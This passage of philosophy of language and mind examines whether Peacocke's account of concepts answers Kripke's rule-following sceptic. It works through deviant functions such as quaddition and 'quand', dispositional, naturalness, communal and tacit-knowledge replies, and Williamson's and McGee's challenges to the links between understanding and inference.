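Peacocke's claim that concepts are normative also differs from the simple argument. According to Ludwig, Peacocke thinks that a concept can help determine what counts as a reason for accepting a thought, even apart from what it contributes to the thought's truth conditions. Ludwig's example is his own thoughts *I think* and *Ludwig thinks*, which are necessarily equivalent. He may have a reason to accept *I think* just because it contains the concept that "I" expresses, but he has no such reason to accept *Ludwig thinks*. If he lost his memory and forgot his name, he could still judge that he was thinking, but he would need evidence to judge that Ludwig was thinking.

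Sorting thoughts into true and false can't capture this difference, and neither can a norm that comes from the attitude alone, since he would be making a judgement in both cases. The sceptics' best reply is that the two concepts differ in a purely descriptive way. Anyone who thinks *I think* thinks something true, but not everyone who thinks *Ludwig thinks* does. On this view, the difference gives him a reason only because there are already norms on judgement. Concepts would then determine which judgements he has reason to make without being normative themselves. This claim is weaker than Peacocke's, but it keeps what Peacocke needs for an account of which transitions are rational.

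### Two constraints from naturalism

If concepts do supply reasons, Peacocke has to reconcile this with his naturalism. This naturalism requires every explanation of an event or of a state of affairs in time to be causal, and every truth to supervene on purely descriptive truths.

The causal constraint seems to leave concepts with no role, since they are abstract objects and cause nothing. Peacocke replies that we can use an abstract object to describe something that has causes and effects. We use the number one when we say that there is one computer on a desk, but we could say the same thing without mentioning a number. Similarly, to say that John believes that Lincoln Plaza is square is to say that he is in a state with a certain relational property, which is necessary and sufficient for having that belief. The possession conditions for the concepts in the belief are supposed to specify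 that property. Ludwig objects that Peacocke's sketch of it still mentions John's other attitudes, such as taking his experience at face value. Until Peacocke can eliminate these, he hasn't described John's state without using contents.

Peacocke relies on his determination theory to meet the supervenience constraint. Ludwig objects that Peacocke does not say what kind of necessity supervenience involves. If it involves only laws of nature, a brute law linking each normative truth to a descriptive one would satisfy the constraint, and this would be so easy that philosophers would have no reason to worry about concepts. Ludwig thinks it very unclear that Peacocke has given any reason to believe that the alternative, non-normative conditions that are *conceptually* sufficient for having a concept, can be found.

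A reading between these would suit Peacocke better. Descriptive truths might determine the normative ones in every possible situation, whatever the laws of nature, even if nobody can define normative words in descriptive terms. The determination theory would then state how. That would be more than a brute law, but Peacocke would still have to explain why the theory is true.

If the sceptics about normativity are right, Peacocke has less to reconcile with naturalism. For conjunction, his determination theory needs only the notion of preserving truth, which the sceptics regard as descriptive. For a concept like red, Ludwig suggested requiring only that a thinker's judgements be rational, and philosophers dispute whether rationality is normative.

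### What the accounts still have to explain

If meaning carries no obligations, Kripke's normativity objection to dispositional theories loses its force, but his objection from error does not. A dispositional theorist still needs a principle for working out, from a speaker's dispositions, including her dispositions to make mistakes, that she means addition. Kripke's sceptic can ask why that principle is right, rather than another on which the same dispositions show that she means quaddition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following discusses readings of Kripke on which the normativity objection is a demand for justification. On those readings, denying that meaning carries obligations does not answer the objection.

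Millikan has the least to give up, because defenders of theories like hers already treat functional norms as descriptive. But she still has to show that learning gives "plus" the function of standing for addition. Peacocke has the same problem as the dispositional theorist, because he has to defend his determination theory against rival ways of assigning semantic values.

Olivia Sultanescu presents the difficulty for Ginsborg as a dilemma. Whether a use is correct must not depend on the speaker's own view of it, yet she must have some view of it, or her use will be arbitrary. Sultanescu argues that Ginsborg's current account gives the speaker a view of her use but doesn't make correctness independent of that view, and that changing the account to make correctness independent leaves the speaker without a view. Neither half of the dilemma involves an obligation, so the sceptics' arguments don't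 remove it.

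## The sceptic's challenge to the form of a transition

Kripke's sceptic can ask of Peacocke's account, as he did of dispositional ones, what makes it true that a thinker means addition and not quaddition by "plus". Conjunction is an easy test for the account because its truth table has only four rows, but a possession condition for addition must settle the answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

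### A possession condition for addition

Two equations are enough to define addition for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The successor of a number is the number that comes next.

x + 0 = x  
x + the successor of y = the successor of (x + y)

Peacocke, as Båve reports in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, proposes that having the concept of addition consists in finding the Peano axioms for "+" primitively compelling. The Peano axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, and those for "+" are the two equations above. We can restate the proposal in the style of the condition for conjunction. Addition is then the concept C to possess which a thinker must find the following primitively compelling, because of their form:

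the judgement that n C 0 is n  
the transition from "n C k is m" to "n C the successor of k is the successor of m"

The determination theory assigns to C the function that makes every judgement and transition of these forms correct. We can find its value for 68 and 57 by starting with "68 C 0 is 68" and taking the successor step 57 times, which gives 125.

Addition is the only function that satisfies both forms. Suppose another function also satisfied them. Pick a first number for which it differs from addition, and take the smallest second number at which the two differ. That second number can't be 0, because the judgement about 0 fixes the value there. If it is greater than 0, the two functions agree at the number just before it, so by the successor step they must also agree at this one, which is a contradiction.

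Quaddition violates the judgement about 0, which requires 57 quus 0 to be 57, whereas 57 quus 0 is 5 because 57 is not less than 57. Quaddition also violates the successor step, because 2 quus 56 is 58 but 2 quus 57 is 5, not 59.

On this account, a thinker does not need to be disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers. The account also deals with the speaker who never carries, and so always answers 28 to 19 + 19 and 10 to 19 + 1. If she still finds the step from "19 + 0 is 19" to "19 + 1 is 20", and others like it, primitively compelling, then her "+" stands for addition and those answers are mistakes, however often she gives them.

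Båve likes the general idea but thinks it psychologically unrealistic to require that people find these axioms compelling. He suggests an inference about counting instead. If there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing belongs to both kinds, one can infer that there are m + n things altogether. This excludes quaddition too, since 68 apples and 57 pears make more than 5 pieces of fruit. But the successor step may be less demanding than it looks. A child who works out 5 + 3 on her fingers by saying "six, seven, eight" takes something like this step three times, though she could not state an equation.

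Both versions assume the thinker already has some concepts of number. If her word "successor" stood for a function that returned to 5 after some enormous number, the two forms would not give her addition. The sceptic could therefore question "successor" first, as he questioned "count" when the speaker tried to explain "plus". Even if he grants her the concept of successor, he can still challenge the notion of form.

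### Which form she responds to

Peacocke requires the thinker to find the transitions compelling because they are of the listed forms. She has taken only finitely many of them, however, and each is an instance of many forms. Let N be a number so large that nobody could ever take it in, and consider a deviant successor step:

from "n C k is m" to "n C the successor of k is the successor of m", if k is less than N  
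from "n C k is m" to "n C the successor of k is 5", otherwise

Together with the judgement that n C 0 is n, this form also determines exactly one function, which gives the sum when the second number is N or less and 5 otherwise. Every step the thinker has taken fits the deviant form as well as the ordinary one. The sceptic can agree that a few forms settle infinitely many answers, and still ask what makes it the case that the thinker responds to the ordinary form rather than the deviant one.

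He can do the same with "and". Suppose "quand" is a connective that works like this:

"p quand q" is true if and only if p and q are both true, when the whole sentence has at most a million words  
"p quand q" is true if and only if at least one of p and q is true, when the sentence is longer

The step from "it is cold quand wet" to "it is wet" preserves truth, and so does every other short step of this kind. But if p is a true sentence of a million words and q is a short false one, "p quand q" is true, and the step to q leads from a truth to a falsehood. A thinker who meant quand would never have reasoned differently from one who meant "and". (A thought has no words, so for thoughts the limit would apply to the number of constituents.)

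Peacocke can reply that the semantic value of a connective is a truth function, which depends only on truth values and so can't vary with the length of the sentences it connects. Short sentences provide all four combinations of truth values, so short inferences fix the whole truth table. This is a good reply if the thinker's connective stands for a truth function, but the sceptic will ask what makes it stand for one. Peacocke has no similar reply for addition, because addition and its deviant rivals are all functions from pairs of numbers to numbers.

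The causal reading of "because" helps more. Suppose the sceptic sets the limit at fifty words, and the thinker has never met a longer conjunction. If she met one, she would treat it in the same way, so the number of words makes no difference to how she reasons. This excludes the fifty-word limit, although her past inferences alone do not. But length does make a difference at a million words, because she can't take in the sentence. We would naturally say that her understanding still covers this sentence and that only her memory fails. The sceptic will answer that she draws no conclusion from it, and that this fits "quand" as well as "and".

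One of Ludwig's worries about Peacocke's book becomes more serious here. Ludwig doubted that a concept's role in a person's thinking would usually fit just one assignment of semantic values, but he allowed that the role of conjunction might. It does if the role consists of all steps of a certain form. If the role consists only of steps that the thinker is able to take, it fits more than one assignment, because those steps fit both "and" and "quand".

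Ludwig also worried that a thinker needs the concept of a connective to recognise the form of an inference. If she must recognise the form, the sceptic can ask what makes hers the concept of that connective rather than one that applies only to short sentences. If she does not need to recognise it, it seems that only her dispositions and their causes can settle which form it is. So Peacocke must either give a better account of these dispositions or appeal to something else.

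### Simple inferences as dispositions

Båve thinks that Kripke chose an implausible target. Nobody would say that to mean *prime* a speaker must be disposed to tell of every number whether it is prime, and meaning addition does not require being able to add every pair of numbers either. His own condition for conjunction mentions only very easy inferences. A thinker has the concept if and only if, for some concept c and for all p and q, two conditionals hold:

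- If she considered inferring p (or q) from the compound that c forms from p and q, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.
- If she considered inferring that compound from p and q, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.

She must consider the inference for an appropriate time, neither a nanosecond nor an hour. "Immediately" means she does not rely on other beliefs or earlier inferences. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves her, whether or not it is a good one.

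This deals with many apparent exceptions. A logician may refuse a step because of an eccentric theory, and someone who disbelieves the conclusion may give up a premise instead, but both have motivating reasons. A drunk person who can consider the step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" can probably also take it. To allow for moments when a neuron fails to fire, Båve requires only that the conditionals hold sufficiently often during a sufficiently long period. A thinker can meet this condition and still reason badly with "and" in harder cases, so Båve has a good answer to the objection from error.

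Båve's answer to the objection from finitude is weaker. A thinker who infers nothing from a million-word conjunction is not a counterexample, because she cannot entertain the conjunction and so cannot consider the inference. But since the conditionals cover every p and q, it must still be true that if she could consider it, she would infer each part. Båve accepts this, but the sceptic will say that if she means quand, she would do something else. The idealisation is easier to accept at first for simple inferences, because dropping half of a long sentence takes more memory than dropping half of a short one, but no more skill. However, there is no longest sentence, so eventually she would need the universe-sized brain that Boghossian thought irrelevant to what she can do now. Båve thinks others have rebutted the objection that dispositions do not determine what a word applies to, and he sets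 it aside.

Some philosophers say instead that a thinker has the unlimited disposition but something masks it, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. *Dispositions, rules, and finks* (2007) objects that some interfering factors are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. Limited memory, for example, is a feature of the thinker herself, whereas packing material can be removed without changing the glass.

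Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster*, which proposed counting only normal situations, also applies dispositions to single steps, such as carrying 1 in the seventeenth column of a long sum. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, notes that Warren requires the speaker to give the same answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind, in addition to requiring that the proportion of other answers tend towards zero.

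Berg invents a deviant function, temporal quaddition, that passes the test about proportions. Suppose someone keeps asking a speaker for 68 + 57, and she always says 125. Temporal quaddition requires 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and 125 on the rest. Her answers conflict with it on 4 of the first 10 attempts, 25 of the first 100 and 168 of the first 1,000, and the proportion of conflicts tends towards zero because primes become rarer. Warren could reply that addition fits all her answers. But he allows for occasional mistakes, and whenever she makes one, some artificial function fits her answers better than addition.

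Berg also asks what makes a speaker's uses of "+" all uses of one symbol. "Bank" sometimes refers to a financial institution and sometimes to the side of a river, and perhaps "+" likewise means addition on most occasions and quaddition on a few. Peacocke's forms raise the same question. For the step from "p C q" to "q" to preserve truth, q must have the same content in both places. Someone who concludes from "it is raining and the bank is closed" that the riverbank is closed has not taken a step of that form. So an account of form has to take some facts about sameness of content for granted.

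A further problem is to say which dispositions determine what a speaker means. Guardo, in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, asks why the answers she would give when sober determine this, and not those she would give when drunk. Peacocke has part of an answer, because he counts only the steps that she finds primitively compelling. But someone drunk might find a fallacy compelling. To explain which factors interfere with a person's thinking, Warren appeals partly to the conditions in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved. If Peacocke borrowed this explanation, what a thinker means would depend partly on the history of her species, a dependence his account was supposed to avoid.

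These dispositional accounts explain little about what justifies a thinker in taking a step. Båve's account also replaces the compelling transition with immediate inference. He thinks finding a transition compelling would involve thoughts about transitions, which small children lack.

### Natural forms

David Lewis suggested in 1983 that a speaker means addition because cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. As he put it, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he can be read as holding that the best theory of a speaker's usage determines what she means, and that this theory assigns the most natural meanings consistent with that usage. On this reading, "green" means green and not *grue*, the property of being green before a certain time and blue afterwards.

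Peacocke could likewise say that a thinker responds to the most natural of the forms that fit the steps she finds primitively compelling. A clause about a million words or an enormous number makes a form less natural. This answers the objection from finitude, because one form is the most natural even where the thinker's dispositions don't single one out.

Naturalness doesn't explain error on its own, because it is a criterion for choosing only among meanings that fit the data. If the data include every answer a careless adder gives, the meaning has to fit her mistakes too. Peacocke can exclude those mistakes by counting only the steps she finds primitively compelling, so compelling transitions still have an important role alongside naturalness.

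Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to the properties in scientific laws, such as electric charge, and to mathematical functions. Forms of inference would be a further case. Counting the clauses in a definition isn't enough to measure naturalness, because a language with simple words for the deviant forms would need extra clauses to define the ordinary ones. Peacocke would have to say that the ordinary steps are more alike whatever language we use to describe them. James Shaw hopes to avoid Lewis's metaphysics by appealing to regularity and uniformity in the everyday sense. He says that addition is the most regular continuation of our clearly good uses of "plus". But he needs an account of which uses are clearly good, and Peacocke's compelling steps might supply one.

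The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also predicts that critics will repeat against Lewis the objection that Kripke and Wright made to simplicity, that a speaker knows what she means without inferring it. The objection shows that she doesn't use naturalness as evidence of what she means, but naturalness could still help determine it. It is harder to explain why she normally has authority about what she means if her meaning depends partly on objective similarities about which she has no special authority. A related complaint in the entry is that Lewis seems to leave the speaker no part in choosing what her words stand for. Peacocke gives her a part, since the chosen form must fit steps that she finds compelling.

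The sceptic also requires that whatever makes 125 correct should justify the speaker in giving that answer. Naturalness helps to determine which answer is correct, but a speaker who has never considered naturalness can't rely on it as a reason.

### Understanding as basic

McDowell and Stroud would refuse to look for something that fixes the form. McDowell thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can accord with it. On his view, a thinker who understands "and" is not in a state that could equally be an understanding of "quand". Stroud thinks the sceptic's demand can't be satisfied. The sceptic wants facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, and rules for what to say given those facts.

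If they are right, a thinker's understanding already settles how "and" applies to a million-word sentence and which of her inferences are slips, regardless of what she would do with a larger brain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can give up the idea that something instructs the speaker and still ask what makes standards of correctness possible. McDowell suspects that this question seems urgent only to someone who is already confused. He may be right, but he needs to identify the confusion in this version of the question, which doesn't assume that every thought needs an interpretation.

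Some anti-reductionists offer more of an explanation. Verheggen argues that a person can have standards of correctness only if she is aware that she might be mistaken, and that this awareness depends on communicating with someone else about things around them. Verheggen means this as a necessary condition for language and thought, but we can't use it to work out which form a particular person responds to.

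Treating understanding as basic would weaken Peacocke's account considerably. If a thinker responds to the ordinary form only because she already understands "and", her response can't explain what it is to understand "and". The possession condition could still be true, but it would describe what people who have the concept do without explaining how they have it.

He might also have to give up his naturalism, which requires all truths to supervene on descriptive ones. Boghossian argues that, because thinkers are finite, facts about meaning do not supervene on facts that leave meaning out if facts about meaning are determinate. Some anti-reductionists accept supervenience, but they have to explain how a thinker's finite dispositions and surroundings could determine a meaning that settles infinitely many cases.

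### Agreement with other people

On Kripke's own solution, people may say that someone means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and her mistakes are not bizarre. Saying so helps others know what to expect of her. A customer who wants five apples, for example, does better with a grocer who adds than with one who quadds. Similarly, adults might say that a child understands "and" once she draws the same simple conclusions as they do.

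Agreement can't exclude "quand", because nobody in the community has ever considered a million-word conjunction. Kripke can reply that he doesn't claim agreement makes it a fact that people mean "and". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same problem arises again for statements about what people mean. If there is a rule for when someone may say "she means addition", the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule rather than one that changes on some future date.

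Communal accounts explain one speaker's errors better than errors a whole community shares. When one speaker answers 5 to 68 + 57, everyone else can correct her. But on a foggy night a whole community might take some cows for horses, and calling them horses would still be a mistake. Communal accounts do have an advantage on normativity because, as Berg grants, they at least state a criterion of correctness that doesn't depend on the individual speaker.

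Brandom's version relies on norms from the start. A person who asserts that it is cold and wet commits herself, in the eyes of other speakers, to its being wet, whether or not she finds the step compelling. She can fail to acknowledge a commitment, so error is possible. But nobody has ever attributed a commitment on the basis of a million-word sentence, so the commitments people do attribute fit both "and" and "quand". George Wilson suggests that what we mean is settled only over time. Since nobody will ever deal with the million-word sentence, it would then never have a settled truth condition.

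One can also keep the agreement and give up correctness. Guardo, in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, accepts that there are no criteria of correctness for words and explains meaning as agreement in dispositions. For an isolated speaker, the stability of her dispositions matters instead. People could still communicate, and they would all move from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet", but nothing would make that step correct.

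For all these philosophers, compelling transitions could help explain why people agree, but the standard, where there is one, would come from the community. Peacocke would then have to give up his view that two people who find the same transitions primitively compelling have the same concept, whatever their surroundings.

### What Peacocke needs to add

The four proposals would leave Peacocke's account in different positions:

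| Proposal | Finitude | Error | Normativity | Role of the compelling transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispositions | Only by assuming how a thinker would treat sentences she can't take in | Largely, for "and" | Little on justification | None in Båve's version |
| Natural forms | Yes, if some forms are objectively more natural | Yes, combined with Peacocke's choice of steps | Correctness but not justification | Provides the steps that the form must fit |
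| Understanding as basic | Yes, but without explaining how | Yes, but without explaining how | Yes, but without explaining how | Describes understanding but does not explain it |
| Communal agreement | No | For individuals but not whole communities | A public standard, except in Guardo's version | Helps explain why people agree |

Peacocke's account can't answer the sceptic on its own. Given the right forms, it excludes quaddition and every other rival to addition. But it doesn't explain what makes those the forms a thinker responds to, and her dispositions settle this only for thoughts she can consider.

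Natural forms seem the best addition, because they help with the cases that a thinker's dispositions don't cover. Kripke's sceptic can still deny that some forms are objectively more alike than others, and if he is right, Peacocke has no answer to "quand". Millikan's argument about the hoverfly depends on a similar assumption, so neither account has an advantage here. For Millikan, the natural generalisation has to fit the past successes that explain why a mechanism exists, whereas for Peacocke it has to fit the steps that a thinker now finds compelling.

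## Whether understanding requires finding an inference compelling

On Peacocke's account, everyone who has a concept finds certain steps involving it compelling. Timothy Williamson denies that understanding requires this. In "Understanding and Inference" (2003) and *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that someone can fully understand a word and still reject any given sentence or inference that contains it.

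### Doubting that every vixen is a vixen

In *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), Williamson argues against the claim that for some sentences, necessarily, anyone who understands the sentence assents to it. If there are such sentences, "Every vixen is a vixen" should be one of them. Williamson describes two people who understand it and don't assent.

Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory according to which there are no foxes, and so no vixens. He therefore rejects "every vixen is a vixen". Stephen thinks that some creatures are borderline vixens. On his theory of vagueness, "if this is a vixen, it is a vixen" is neither true nor false of them, so "every vixen is a vixen" is neither true nor false either.

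Peter and Stephen need not mean anything unusual by "every". We can imagine that both have published articles on the logic of the word and insist that they are using it in its ordinary English sense. A person doesn't give a word a new meaning just by having a wrong theory about what it means. Peter's logical premise isn't even eccentric, since traditional Aristotelian logic allowed the step from "every F is a G" to "some F is a G".

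The same method works for rules of inference. We can imagine an expert on conjunction who comes to doubt, for theoretical reasons, that one can always infer p from "p and q". For "if", Williamson can point to a real expert with this kind of doubt.

### McGee's case against modus ponens

McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argued that one can have good reason to believe "if A then B" and A, but no reason to believe B. His main example is the American presidential election of 1980. Shortly before it, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls could reason as follows:

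If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.  
A Republican will win.  
So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Suppose the polls justified giving Reagan a 70% chance, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. The first premise is certain, because there were only two Republicans in the race. The second is 75% likely. To assess the conclusion, suppose that Reagan doesn't win. That leaves Carter's 25% and Anderson's 5%, so the chance that Anderson wins is 5/30, or about 17%. Together the premises are also 75% likely, so the drop to 17% doesn't come from adding up small doubts about each.

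The argument would pose no problem if "if" were the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. The conclusion would then mean only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is what the second premise amounts to. But McGee points out that people who had seen the polls wouldn't accept that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would.

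He traces the trouble to a principle called exportation, which permits the step from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B then C". English speakers seem to rely on it all the time. Combined with modus ponens, it gives the following derivation:

1. If Reagan or Anderson wins, and Reagan doesn't, then Anderson does. (This is a truth of logic.)
2. If Reagan or Anderson wins, then if Reagan doesn't, Anderson does. (From 1, by exportation.)
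3. Reagan or Anderson will win.
4. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. (From 2 and 3, by modus ponens.)

The same steps would take us from any material conditional to the corresponding English one. Anyone who thinks English conditionals are stronger than material ones has to restrict exportation or modus ponens. McGee restricts modus ponens. He thinks it holds for simple conditionals, and that logicians generalised too hastily from these to conditionals that contain other conditionals.

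Some philosophers don't blame modus ponens for McGee's puzzle. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* argues that if it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough, then it isn't always rational to believe what follows from one's rational beliefs by classical logic. Modus ponens could then still preserve truth. Williamson can use the case whether or not modus ponens is valid. If it is, McGee is a distinguished logician who understands "if" and rejects a valid rule for it. If it isn't, understanding "if" can hardly require accepting every instance of the rule.

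McGee's case differs from Peter's because one can feel its force without any special theory. As Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) describe his examples, one feels compelled to accept the premises but is perplexed by the conclusion. Peacocke could respond by including only steps with simple conditionals in the possession condition for "if", and McGee would meet that condition. But Peacocke would be drawing this boundary in light of the counterexample, which suggests that a rule can seem compelling in general while some of its instances do not.

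### Whether a rejected step can stay compelling

Peacocke requires a thinker to find certain steps compelling, which is possible without accepting them, just as the two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, defends the link between understanding and inference in this way. He imagines an expert, Vanna, who rejects the rule taking us from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" because she thinks it fails in some remote field such as quantum mechanics. When she considers the step on its own, it still seems as irresistible to her as to anyone else, so she satisfies Peacocke's condition. Peter and Stephen could satisfy a similar condition for "every".

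Williamson replies that Vanna might eventually lose even the disposition to agree, as people lose other habits. She would still remember what it was like to take the step, expect other people to take it, and be able to argue with them about it. She would feel like someone who had overcome a common fallacy.

Boghossian answers that this description covers two different changes. If Vanna's theory leads her to stop accepting the step, she may still find it primitively compelling. She is a counterexample only if she finds the step not at all compelling even when she sets the theory aside. But if she can explain why anyone accepts the step only by their upbringing, Boghossian doubts that she still has our concept of conjunction. Experts can change concepts too. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, "simultaneous" expresses a three-place relation rather than a two-place one, and saying so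 doesn't insult his intelligence. Boghossian also challenges Williamson to describe a child who learns "and" and clearly understands it, but never finds the step at all plausible.

The challenge is a good one, but it concerns how people acquire the concept, and a thinker might need something to acquire a concept that she doesn't need in order to keep it. Suppose Vanna stops finding the step compelling overnight. The next morning she gives the same lecture against the rule and follows her audience's objections as well as she did the day before. Boghossian has to allow that she may now be talking about something else. We can say what changed in the relation with "simultaneous", but there seems to be no comparable change in what Vanna's "and" contributes to her sentences.

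### Dispositions and deference

Other defenders of the link require only a disposition to assent, either in the person or in some mechanism in her brain. Peter doesn't seem to have the personal kind, since we can suppose that nothing would persuade him to accept the sentence. He might have a mechanism that would produce assent if his theory didn't interfere. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* objects that this suggestion relies on doubtful assumptions about human reasoning, which even if true would be contingent facts about human beings. A possession condition is supposed to hold for any thinker. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, adds that talk of a blocked disposition is ad hoc, because there is no evidence that Peter has one.

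For conjunction, it is easier to say what the evidence would be. If someone tells Vanna that the milk and the eggs are in the fridge, she will presumably look there for the milk. Regularly acting this way would show that she is disposed to infer a conjunct from a conjunction, whatever she publishes. But it wouldn't show that she finds the inference *primitively* compelling. She might instead be relying on a belief that the rule is reliable in everyday cases, though not in all.

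Another reply is that deviant theorists only partly understand their words and depend on others for their meaning. In Tyler Burge's well-known example, a patient says he has arthritis in his thigh. His word still means arthritis, a disease of the joints, because he uses it as part of a community in which doctors know what it means. The reply may be right about a student who rejects modus ponens after half understanding a lecture, but it doesn't fit McGee, because he is one of the people to whom the rest of us would defer. Wikforss also thinks it is unclear what full understanding could require beyond meaning the right thing by a word.

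### One step or many

Williamson explains these cases by saying that orthodoxy on many points can compensate for unorthodoxy on one. Peter uses "every" just as other people do when he isn't discussing logic or foxes, and Williamson thinks that is enough for him to count as understanding it. Wikforss agrees that no single sentence can test understanding, but she denies that understanding could be independent of all of a person's beliefs. Williamson says that people fail to understand a word when they have too little causal contact with the practice of using it. Wikforss objects that two people can share a concept without any contact between them, as Williamson accepts, so contact can't explain what it is to have the concept. She concludes that understanding is linked to a person's beliefs taken together. Warren goes further in *Defending understanding-assent links* (2021) and argues that Williamson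 hasn't refuted even links to single sentences.

Paolo Casalegno's example of Mary helps clarify what a looser link would mean for Peacocke. Mary has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences, but she can describe what she sees, such as "The box is red and the book is blue". Casalegno thinks we would naturally take her "and" to mean what ours does. Boghossian replies that someone with this disability doesn't have *full mastery* of the word. He adds that it is hard to see how describing scenes could show an understanding of "if", and that there may be more than one way to master a concept.

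The appeal to full mastery does little to help Peacocke, because his conditions are for possessing a concept at all. The idea of several routes is more promising. If Mary affirms the sentence when both parts are true and denies it when either is false, her descriptions determine the whole truth table for "and". A determination theory could use them to assign her word its usual semantic value, much as Peacocke's theory uses judgements about visible things to determine the value of "red". If he accepted this, he would have to give up the claim that everyone who has the concept of conjunction finds the same three transitions compelling.

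### The suppression experiments

Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, cite a review of psychological studies in which 89% to 100% of adults, depending on the study, endorsed modus ponens when they had no prior beliefs about the sentences. Only 41% to 81% endorsed modus tollens, the step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A", though it is also valid in classical logic.

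Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, showed that people will reject modus ponens too. She used arguments like this one:

If she has an essay due, she will work late in the library.  
She has an essay due.  
So she will work late in the library.

Almost all of Byrne's participants thought that the conclusion followed. When she added the premise that the student will work late in the library if it stays open, only 38% did. In classical logic, adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid.

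Other researchers have found the same effect. Cariani and Rips collected results from experiments between 1989 and 2005 in which people were asked whether a conclusion followed, or to produce one that did. With an additional premise of this kind, the median acceptance rate was about half. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, replicated the effect with arguments such as one about a visitor to New York who goes to the Guggenheim if it is still open.

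Participants might have been judging how likely the conclusion was, given what they knew about libraries. To guard against this, Cariani and Rips told their own participants to click "logically follows" only if the last statement had to be true when the others were. The 47 students in their two experiments each judged 48 arguments, made by putting twelve everyday topics into four forms. Suppression still occurred under these instructions.

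These results seem to count against Peacocke, who requires a thinker to find a step compelling because of its form. People who read "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" and "It was raining" conclude that she got wet. Adding "If she fell into the pond, Alicia got wet" makes almost no difference, but adding "If Alicia forgot her umbrella, Alicia got wet" makes them much less likely to draw that conclusion. The two arguments seem to have the same form, so Byrne concluded that people's willingness to use modus ponens depends on content as well as form. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, describe the effect as a challenge to every theory on which formal rules such as modus ponens are part of a mental logic.

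But someone can refuse a conclusion because she has stopped believing a premise. Cariani and Rips suggest that a conditional is true when its second part holds in every relevant situation in which its first part does, and that new premises can change which situations are relevant. At first people think only of evenings when the library is open. The added premise makes them also consider evenings when it is closed, and on some of those evenings the original conditional is false. If this is right, participants who reject the conclusion haven't rejected modus ponens, because they no longer accept both premises at once.

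It would be absurd to say that most of Byrne's participants stopped understanding "if" when they read about the library's opening hours. So understanding doesn't require people to accept every argument with the outward form of modus ponens. Peacocke can agree, because his condition concerns the step considered on its own. Nearly everyone accepts the simple form, but that doesn't establish his condition either. Even if every adult accepted it, that would be a fact about human beings and not about what understanding requires. The experiments also recorded what people thought followed, not whether they had inferred it from something else. Peacocke might rely most on the gap between modus ponens and modus tollens, which is what one would expect if people take the first step immediately and have to work out the second. But both steps could be immediate, with one harder than the other.

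### From compelling steps to tacit knowledge

Peacocke changed his account in 1998, in a paper on what he called implicit conceptions. Some people can use a concept before anyone can state the principles that govern it. In one of his examples, Newton and Leibniz relied on the mathematical concept of a limit in developing the calculus, but neither could define it satisfactorily. People can also recognise a new principle as valid when they first meet it. A list of steps that they already find compelling doesn't seem to explain this. Peacocke's explanation is that they have an implicit conception, which is tacit knowledge that guides their use of the concept even if they can't state it. For conjunction, it could be the knowledge that "p and q" is true just when p is true and q is true.

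The content of this knowledge includes the concept of conjunction. Peacocke had previously barred possession conditions from ascribing such attitudes to the thinker, but he dropped this restriction. He argues that the new conditions are still informative, because we can use our own mastery of a concept to work out what someone with the implicit conception would think in a given situation. D. Gene Witmer, reviewing *Truly Understood* (2008) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accepts this but thinks it understates the change. Peacocke originally wanted to explain what makes it the case that a thinker has a concept. Witmer asks what purpose any further possession conditions serve if the answer is now that she has tacit knowledge involving that concept.

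In *Truly Understood*, Peacocke explains concepts primarily in terms of reference. A concept's rule of reference specifies what makes something its reference. Peacocke holds that this rule makes the concept the one it is, and that the norms distinctive of a concept depend on its nature, so the rule must help to explain the norms. To have the concept *oval*, for example, a thinker must tacitly know that for something to be oval is for it to be the same shape as things of *this* sort, where "this" draws on her ability to recognise oval things by sight. That explains why she ought to compare shapes when she judges whether an unfamiliar object is oval.

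For conjunction, this seems to reverse the order of explanation. On the 1992 account, the three compelling steps determine the truth function. On the later view, the truth function explains why the steps are correct, and tacit knowledge of it can explain why a thinker finds them compelling. The theory no longer treats the steps as basic, though they can still be basic in her conscious reasoning, since she doesn't derive them from anything she could state.

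The new view handles Williamson's cases better. Vanna could still tacitly know the truth table after she stopped finding the step at all compelling, just as people can know the grammar of their language while holding a mistaken theory of it. But Peacocke now has to explain what makes the rule she tacitly knows the one for "and" and not the one for "quand", the connective that works differently in sentences of over a million words. Witmer likewise asks what it is to have such knowledge. Peacocke suggests that psychologists might identify brain states that realise it. Kripke's sceptic could then ask why those states represent one rule and not the other, as he did about the speaker's dispositions.

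### Psychological reality and factual belief

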